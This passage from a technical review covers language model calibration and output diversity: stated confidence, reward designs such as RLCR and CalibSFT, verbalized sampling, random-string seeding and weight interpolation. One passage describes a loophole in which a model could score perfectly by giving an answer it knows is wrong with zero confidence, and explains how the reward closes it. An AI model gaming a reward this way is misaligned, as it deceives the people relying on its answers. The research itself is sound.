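Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six tests here, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it worsens calibration. The harm is clearer when the model is asked for its confidence during training and the biased reward model scores the reply. The ECE then rose above its SFT level on five tests, and the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, so the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

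Both corrections lowered the ECE on every test, with little change in accuracy or in the model's scores as a general assistant. But they did little to improve how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.59, and was only 0.58 on CommonsenseQA, where its ECE fell to 0.046. The corrections mostly lowered the average confidence, so they gave users little help in deciding which answers to check.

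### Stated confidence in newer models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six question sets. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Whether they were overconfident or underconfident depended on how hard the questions were. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on the easier questions from SciQ and the SAT reading section.

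Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. The models' confidence rose too little as the margin widened. It averaged 34.2% for a margin of one year and 80.5% for 20 years, while the true probabilities were 9.6% and 92.0%.

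On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. They also rounded less. Multiples of 5% made up 61.1% of their stated probabilities, compared with 91.4% for the chat models. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds an error of at most 2.5 points, so it does little harm in itself, but it suggests that a model is choosing from a few familiar values. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the models differ in other ways and a life-table question suits a model that can work through the arithmetic.

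Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The ECEs were close, with stated confidence often slightly better. This is weak evidence about which source is better in general, because the models reasoned before answering. Once a model has named option C in its reasoning, the token C becomes very likely whether or not C is correct.

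In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 mostly newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

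Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so this doesn't necessarily mean their stated confidence was uninformative. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time and scored 0.191. It would have scored 0.220 if it had stated 67.3% after every answer, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. By the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as it would have with a constant confidence, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse.

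GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort it was 0.121, which is too close to the standard score to show a difference.

Poor calibration also matters when one model passes its confidence to another. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents solve mazes together, with each agent seeing only part of the maze. Stating probabilities for the possible moves was often no better than naming a single move. Once the probabilities were adjusted with a correction learned from earlier outcomes, they consistently led to better decisions.

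### Rewarding an honest probability

If training questions have checkable answers, developers can reward the stated probability directly. They need a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives a model the best expected score when it states the true probability.

Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The squared error is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so its expected value is

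q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − q)² is zero only when c equals q. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, stating 0.95 gives 0.27, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

The penalty must use the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. If it used the absolute difference, the expected penalty at q = 0.7 would be 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at a stated confidence of c = 1. PPO-C has the same weakness because its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so the best report is 1 when the expected reward is above average and 0 when it is below.

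The Brier score alone would leave a loophole, since a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), closes it by adding a point for a right answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the reward as

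R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q), which equals q². This rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

### What the training achieves

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the RLCR reward, which is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating a confidence of 0.358, the model's accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

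In a separate comparison with other methods, the trained model's ECE was 0.036, down from 0.357, and the share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Fine-tuning the model to copy target confidences gave ECEs above 0.2 and lowered the share of exact matches. Scaling the original model's stated confidence by a single temperature reduced the ECE only to 0.185. Temperature scaling was probably at a disadvantage, because no temperature can bring a stated confidence of 0.9 below 0.5, and the model was right only about a quarter of the time. A correction that could also shift the confidence downwards would have been a fairer comparison.

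Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning, so that another program could look up evidence before the model answered. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, the model maximizes its expected score by using it whenever its chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of replies with a proper answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%, so much of the accuracy gain may have come from better formatting.

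Reinforcement learning can only adjust how often a model gives confidence values that it already samples, and the push towards each value is proportional to how often the model samples it. If the right confidence is 0.3 and the model almost never gives 0.3, training will mostly shift it between the high values it already uses. Wang and colleagues found that, before such training, fewer than 5% of responses from three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong.

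Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question that the model gets right 20 times out of 50, the target is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, which averages to the success rate of 0.4 across the 50 responses. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for every target value, so the model trains on the whole range. It learns to state its confidence from all the responses, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

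Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, most of them factual.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
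| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best calibration and discrimination on both mathematics and other questions, and CalibSFT also improved four other reinforcement learning methods that reward confidence. On mathematics, the combination improved accuracy as well. The results on other questions are much weaker. RLCR alone had a Brier score of 0.311 there, worse than the 0.246 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored. The combination scored 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.248 for the equivalent constant.

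### Restored calibration or a separate skill

Training a model to state its confidence mostly adds a new skill. A base model's calibration comes from pretraining and is a property of the probabilities that determine what the model writes. Stated confidence is extra output that developers have to teach using questions with checkable answers, and the transfer results suggest that these questions need to be similar to the ones the model will be asked in use.

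The skill does seem to draw on information already in the model. Guo and colleagues compared the model's token probabilities before and after training and found that they changed mainly at the digit that gives the confidence, and little in the reasoning. The internal representations at that point also kept nearly the same structure. These results are consistent with a model that could already partly tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones and learned to report the difference. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improved calibration when they measured confidence by token probabilities or agreement between samples, so the benefit may extend beyond the written number.

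The source of a good confidence estimate may not matter to a user who wants to know which answers to check. Asking the model takes almost no extra work, but the quality of its estimates varies so much between models and subjects that it helps to test them on some labelled questions first. Training gives better estimates within the subject it covers, but requires access to the weights, an answer key and, for CalibSFT, 50 responses to every training question.

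Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't make its answers more diverse, even when the stated confidence is accurate. A model can say that Jupiter has a 60% chance of being right and still answer "Jupiter" every time. That is sensible for a factual question, but it doesn't help someone who wants to see the other answers too. In sampling tests, Jang and colleagues similarly found that instruction-tuned models could describe a distribution but couldn't sample from it.

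## Asking for several answers with probabilities

A model that answers "Jupiter" every time can still list Saturn as a possible answer and give it a probability. A program can therefore collect several answers in one call and choose among them. Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to typicality bias, proposed this method and called it verbalized sampling. It works in an ordinary chat window and requires no labelled data, token probabilities or model weights.

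### The prompt and the draw

In the paper's example, the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" produced the same joke in all five calls. Adding "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" produced five different jokes in one call, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, presumably because the rest belongs to jokes the model didn't list. To pick one joke, a program can divide each number by 0.62, which gives the first joke a 29% chance and the last an 11% chance, and then draw one at random using these chances. Someone looking for ideas can read all five.

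In one variant that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model reasons before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for five more responses in the same conversation, so the earlier ones stay in the model's context. A user can also ask only for responses with probabilities below a ceiling, such as 0.1, to push the model towards less common ideas.

### Why a different request might help

The argument for the method starts from an extreme case, a model so collapsed that it always gives its single most likely reply. When asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke. When asked for five, it lists five different jokes, and a random pick from the list gives each a 20% chance. When asked for five jokes with probabilities, it can also indicate that some jokes are more common than others, and a weighted draw could then reproduce the base model's distribution.

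Zhang and colleagues prove that if the stated probabilities are close to the base model's, responses drawn according to them will match the base model's distribution equally closely. This shows that a suitable reply could exist, but not that a tuned model would write it. The proof also assumes that the list contains every possible response, while a list of five jokes about coffee contains only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

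Probabilities matter most when some answers should be more likely than others. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes to a survey question. A list of the possible answers contains "yes" and "no" once each, so a random pick gives "no" half the time. Picking according to stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would correct this. Probabilities wouldn't help with choosing among five equally good jokes, because each should be equally likely anyway.

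### Creative writing

Zhang and colleagues had about ten models continue poems and write stories and jokes, with 100 prompts per task and 30 responses per prompt. They used the verbalized prompt to request five responses per call. Diversity, measured by embedding distance and written as a percentage, rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes, or 1.6 to 2.1 times the level for single requests. These scores include every candidate, so the stated probabilities could affect what the models wrote but not which responses were scored.

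A judge model's quality scores fell slightly, from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. On poems, the loss was about 4 points for two smaller models (GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 3 points for their larger versions. Asking for more poems over several turns raised the average score to 66.4. Having the models reason first also raised the average, but the results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1's diversity on poems rose from 10.6 to 25.6 and its quality fell from 68.6 to 60.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both.

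Zhang and colleagues' results support their conclusion that more capable models benefit more only for poems, and not for every model there. On stories and jokes, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained slightly more diversity from the standard prompt than their larger versions did. On poems, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 6.4 points and GPT-4.1 gained 4.6.

They also followed the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through its training stages. The base model's diversity on poems was 45.4%. With single requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base level. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 30%, or 66.8% of the base level, so the prompt recovered a little over half of the diversity that post-training had removed. Some of the remaining gap may be incoherent text from the base model that users wouldn't want.

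The method also works with higher temperatures. At temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently had a better balance of diversity and quality with verbalized sampling than with single requests or plain lists. Asking for more candidates per call, up to 20, increased diversity but lowered quality. Lower probability ceilings generally increased diversity too, but on questions with a limited set of answers, ceilings below 1% often produced empty replies.

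### Accuracy and refusals

On 300 short factual questions, the most probable of five candidates was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% when the model was asked for only one answer. A program that draws from the five at random to get variety would probably be less accurate than one that keeps the top candidate, because it would sometimes choose an answer to which the model gave a lower probability.

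Zhang and colleagues also sent 353 harmful requests to six models. The refusal rate was 98.2% for single requests, 97.2% for plain lists and 97.5% for verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore produced roughly three fewer refusals than single requests, a difference smaller than the spread in the results. This is reasonable evidence that the prompt doesn't undo safety training, although nobody in this test tried to exploit the prompt.

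### How much a plain list achieves

Zhang and colleagues also asked for five responses without probabilities. The results below use the same embedding scores and human ratings of pairs of responses, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last column gives the share of the total gain that the list without probabilities achieved.

| Task and measure | One response | Plain list | List with probabilities | Share from the list |
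|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |
| Poems, human ratings | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories, human ratings | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes, human ratings | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |

Measured by the embedding scores, most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Some of that gain is almost automatic, because if a completely collapsed model wrote the same five jokes in all six calls, 83% of the pairs among its 30 responses would still be different jokes.

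The human ratings are the best evidence that including probabilities helps with poems and stories, but they cover one model per task and only 30 pairs per method. The difference of 0.30 between the two kinds of story list could come from just nine pairs being rated one point higher.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For GPT-4.1, asking for a plain list left the diversity of poems at 10.6, and adding probabilities raised it to 15.2. For OpenAI's o3, the plain list raised diversity from 13.2 to 26.8, and adding probabilities gave 26.0.

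On 40 questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, single requests covered 10% of the known answers in 100 responses. Plain lists covered 64% and verbalized sampling 67%, but both lowered the share of correct responses from 100% to 96%. Adding probabilities to the lists helped more when Zhang and colleagues used the prompts to generate 1,000 maths questions for training other models. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 30.6% after training on questions from single requests, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling, so plain lists gave about two-thirds of the gain.

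Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found even less benefit from probabilities. The paper is mainly about a program that predicts which of 18 models will give the most varied answers to a prompt, but an appendix compares plain and verbalized requests for all possible answers. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they measured the share of the set that appeared. For open-ended questions, they added up the quality scores of answers with different meanings and divided by the highest possible total. The table gives both measures, in percent, after 50 answers.

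| Request | Llama 8B, fixed | GPT-4o, fixed | Llama 8B, open | GPT-4o, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Same, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Plain list, Zhang-style instructions | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Same, with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

With Zhang-style instructions, which put the request in a general instruction to the model, asking for probabilities helped slightly or made no difference. Ending the user's question with a request for every possible answer did better in all four columns. The wording of the request seems to matter at least as much as whether it asks for probabilities. The comparison covers only two fairly old models, so it doesn't rule out that asking for probabilities helps newer ones.

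Asking for a long list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt by asking for one, two or as many answers as possible per call. When they picked a model at random for each prompt, asking for as many as possible instead of one raised the average number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and on a smaller set of prompts the answers became about a third as long. Later answers in a list also tended to be worse. A long list suits someone who will read it all and choose, but a program that picks one entry at random will often get a worse answer than if it had asked for only one.

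### What the stated probabilities are worth

The probabilities a model states can be informative when the possible answers are few and well known. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to list all 50 US states with probabilities, then compared these with how often each name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. A plain list, which treats every state equally, has a KL divergence of 0.438 from those frequencies. The stated probabilities had a divergence of 0.132 for GPT-4.1 and 0.122 for Claude.

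The web frequencies only roughly approximate the distribution that pretraining produced. New York comes first and Washington third, ahead of Texas, probably because both names also refer to cities. A user who wants every state to have the same chance would do better with the plain list.

There is no sign that stated probabilities help in dialogue. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked by another model to donate to charity, then measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the simulated and real people's final donations. The gap was 0.390 when the model wrote a single reply at each turn, 0.246 when a program drew each reply from five candidates by their stated probabilities, and 0.198 when it ignored the probabilities and drew at random. In the last case the model also chose how many candidates to write, so the smaller gap may not be due only to ignoring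 the probabilities.

Another test replaced "probability" in the prompt with other terms, including "confidence", "percentage" and "perplexity" (which is lower for more likely text). No term was consistently better, so the extra variety probably doesn't depend on the model working out accurate numbers.

Different models also state very different probabilities for the same thing. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, described a traveller to nine open models and asked how likely the traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. When they repeated the question, each model's top destinations settled quickly. But Llama models of different sizes had the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases, and their distributions differed by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.36 to 0.50, where zero means identical. Changing details in the prompt moved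 a model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. The study tested consistency rather than accuracy, but models that disagree this much can't all be accurate, so a stable answer from one model is weak evidence about what travellers would do.

Some evidence suggests that models weight their own candidates sensibly. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked a model for the probability of a statement before and after it saw a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. The model gave either one estimate or five estimates with weights. Asking for five made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 test configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points.

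In 14 of the 15, the estimate with the highest weight moved furthest in the right direction, followed by the weighted average and then the plain average. Part of this ordering is expected, because a weighted average leans towards the estimate with the most weight, but it still suggests that the weights aren't arbitrary. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so Jhang could not test whether the numbers were calibrated. The estimates were also probabilities that a statement is true, which may behave differently from the probability of writing a particular joke.

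### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues extended their sampling test by comparing ten prompts on GPT-4o, with five target distributions and 200 calls per target. Eight prompts asked for a single draw per call. The plain version had a mean total variation distance (TV) of 0.52 from the target. Telling the model about its bias did not change the distance, and showing the model examples lowered it only to 0.50. Step-by-step reasoning had the lowest distance of the eight, at 0.43.

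The other two prompts asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of example draws or as probabilities. Both had a mean TV of 0.03. The list worked without stated probabilities because repeated items can show proportions, such as seven As and three Bs for a 70/30 target. But describing the distribution is easy in this test, since the prompt states the target and the model mostly has to repeat it.

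One of the eight single-draw prompts gave the model a sampling procedure to follow, and its TV was still 0.48. Such a procedure needs a random number, but the model picks some numbers far more often than others. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

Their survey test is harder, because the model has to supply the distribution itself. It uses 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In the usual method for simulating a survey, GPT-4o answers each question as 100 people with different backgrounds, and the answers are counted. This gave a mean TV of 0.46 from the real responses, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked once for the population's distribution. In a check on 20 of the questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57%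 of person-question pairs.

Matching the simulated people to the backgrounds of the real respondents didn't help. Describing was also better on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with a TV of 0.339 against 0.494 for simulated people. On all 100 questions, Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their description prompt and verbalized sampling. Even in the better result, 22% of the probability is misplaced, and nobody could measure the error on a new population without running a real survey.

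### When each call must give one answer

Verbalized sampling provides a single answer only if something outside the model draws one from the distribution. A developer can do this easily in code. If a thousand simulated customers face the same choice, one call to the model can supply the distribution, and ordinary code can make a thousand independent draws from it. The answers in the model's list can't serve as those draws because they aren't independent. A model that has just written a joke about a mugging will avoid writing it again, whereas independent draws sometimes repeat.

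Separate draws from one overall distribution don't work when an answer has to fit a particular person. In a simulation where each character acts on what it said earlier, for example, each reply has to come from a specific character. The program could request a distribution at every turn, as in the donation dialogues, but the model would then generate several replies for each one used.

Jang and colleagues propose a method for this case that needs no extra calls. For each call, their program randomly changes the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description in the prompt. On the survey questions, this reduced the mean TV from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect, so the changes to the question itself seem to matter.

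The added variety also reflected real differences between groups. Across questions, the correlation between simulated and real Democrat-Republican gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68. On five open-ended survey tasks, where there are no options to reorder, rewording alone raised average entropy by 0.98 nats, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. The method is still much less accurate than describing the population. Jang and colleagues also don't know why reordering the options changes the model's top answer.

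### A random string as a seed

A model can also make a better draw by itself if it builds the random number from many small choices. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. The model works out how to do this, and a common method is to add the characters' standard numerical codes and take the remainder after division.

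For a 70/30 choice, the model could write a string, add up its character codes, divide the sum by 10, and answer A if the remainder is 0 to 6 or B if it is 7 to 9. If it writes "xK4", the codes are 120, 75 and 52, which add up to 247. The remainder is 7, so the answer is B.

This can work even if the model has favourite characters, because the biases shrink as the string gets longer. With M equally likely options and n independent characters, Misaki and Akiba prove that the TV from the target is at most

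(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

plus an error that comes from making a limited number of calls. Here dᵢ is the TV between the remainders that character i produces and an even spread. Suppose there are two options and each character has an even code 70% of the time, so every d is 0.2. The bound is 0.2 for one character, 0.032 for three and about 0.00005 for ten.

The characters a model writes are not independent. A second proof allows for this as long as no character becomes almost certain given the ones before it, but it replaces the simple sum with a randomly chosen function. If the model wrote the same string in every call, no procedure could turn it into a random choice.

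In tests with uneven targets, the string brought all five models much closer to the requested proportions. The results are Jensen–Shannon divergences.

| Model | Two options, plain | Two options, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
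| QwQ 32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |

GPT-4o's 0.117 is the score a model would get by always giving the likelier answer to a 70/30 choice. The string did worse than a plain request in one case, when QwQ 32B had to choose evenly between two options, but both divergences were below 0.004.

GPT-4o improved here even though it failed to follow a sampling procedure in Jang and colleagues' test. The likely reason is that a single number, such as 42, can determine the whole result in an ordinary procedure, whereas with a string the result depends on many characters.

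Misaki and Akiba also used the string for open-ended requests, with the model basing a single response on it. They report more diversity than from rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, with no loss of quality. Each call is independent, so a program can run many at once. The method also works with models whose temperature users can't change. The string and the arithmetic use extra tokens, as does the longer reasoning that improved accuracy. When the options are known, a developer can avoid these extra tokens by drawing the answer at random in code.

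## Mixing the tuned model's weights with the base model's

Anyone with the weights of both a tuned model and its base model can average them to make a third model. Averaging requires no training, labelled data or GPU, and the new model runs as fast as either original. Unlike raising the temperature or rewording the prompt, averaging changes the model itself.

The method is called weight interpolation. Each weight θ in the new model is

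θ = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_tuned

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned model. At λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.40 in the base model and 0.44 in the tuned model becomes 0.42. Spherical interpolation, a common variant, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, so the overall size of the weights doesn't shrink in between.

### Why averaging can work

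Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs, and the averaged network can easily lose the abilities of both. For example, two networks with two hidden units each can both return x by computing max(0, x) − max(0, −x). One uses unit 1 for the first term and unit 2 for the second, and the other swaps them. Each weight in one network is then the negative of the corresponding weight in the other, so the weights average to zero and the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

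Large networks that start from different random weights have the same problem. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models made by averaging the weights of independently pretrained language models scored close to random guessing. Averaging worked when the models had continued training from a shared starting point.

A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its units mostly keep their roles. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as often lying in one connected region of weights where the loss stays low. A mixture in that region can still work as a language model, but it may not keep everything the tuned model learned.

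### Averaging to reduce the cost of RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used weight averaging to recover abilities that models lose during RLHF. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA 3B on conversations, then trained it further on responses that a reward model had scored highly. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

Averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF gave a better balance between reward and retained ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. Mixing pretraining text back into the training did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data.

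The model they averaged with the RLHF model had already gone through SFT, so averaging could undo only the effects of RLHF. They measured abilities and reward, but not calibration or diversity.

Lin and colleagues found that the best ratio differs between layers. Averaging only the first eight of 26 layers improved the reward and the benchmark scores. They then divided the network into three parts and searched for the three ratios that gave the highest reward while holding the average ratio fixed. For Zephyr 7B, this slightly raised the win rate against GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading score, from 37.5 to 38.9.

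### Calibration between the two parents

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed released models with their raw base models, which partly reverses every stage of post-training. They first measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE |
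|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

After tuning, every model was far more confident, but accuracy changed by three points at most, so calibration became much worse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

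They then made nine mixtures of each pair, with λ from 0.1 to 0.9. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B with spherical interpolation. IFEval measures instruction-following, and the last column covers the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
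| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.4, the mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base model or the tuned model, and its ECE is about 60% of the way back to the base model's. It is still badly overconfident. It is right 44% of the time, and its average confidence is about 66%, assuming that confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, which makes the ECE the difference between the two averages.

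The mixing method hardly matters. At λ = 0.5, linear and spherical interpolation gave Gemma 3 12B accuracies of 44.04% and 44.07%, with ECEs of 0.266 and 0.265. A third method, DARE-TIES, followed a similar curve.

It is unclear why a mixture can be more accurate than both the base model and the tuned model. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuning pushes the weights into a narrow region of overconfident solutions and that mixing moves them back towards a broader one, but they acknowledge that they have no formal theory of the accuracy gain.

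The size of the gain also depends on which model the mixtures are compared with. They emphasise that the best mixtures of the 12B and 27B models beat the tuned versions by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. But tuning had lowered the accuracy of both models, and the mixtures beat the base models by only 1.9 and 2.5 points. On GPQA the differences are often about one point, and differences that small could easily come from picking the best of nine mixtures on the same questions used to score them.

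Hu and colleagues also conclude that mixing works better and more predictably in larger models. This holds for Gemma 3, where the 4B model gained less than a point. But in Qwen2.5, the 3B model gained the most, 5.1 points over its tuned version, compared with 2.8 for the 7B model. The best λ on MMLU-Pro was between 0.4 and 0.5 for the larger Gemma models, 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5 3B, so a developer can't safely copy a ratio from one family to another.

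The paper argues that mixing has advantages over temperature scaling because it can raise accuracy and needs no labelled questions. But finding the best λ for a given task does take labelled questions, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods' ECEs.

### The loss of instruction-following

The suggested default of λ = 0.5 would be a poor choice for most assistants because it lowers Gemma 3 27B's IFEval score from 80.6% to 51.9%. A more cautious developer might mix in only a tenth of the base model. The table below shows the effect, with the tuned model's score first in each cell and the mixture's second.

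| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8% → 41.4% | 0.533 → 0.430 | 77.1% → 76.2% | 55.8% → 55.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.8% → 49.8% | 0.478 → 0.341 | 80.6% → 77.6% | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8% → 37.8% | 0.469 → 0.267 | 58.0% → 48.2% | 37.5% → 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% → 45.0% | 0.451 → 0.277 | 71.4% → 56.8% | 49.0% → 35.8% |
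| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7% → 37.7% | 0.191 → 0.064 | 73.0% → 39.2% | 19.9% → 15.3% |

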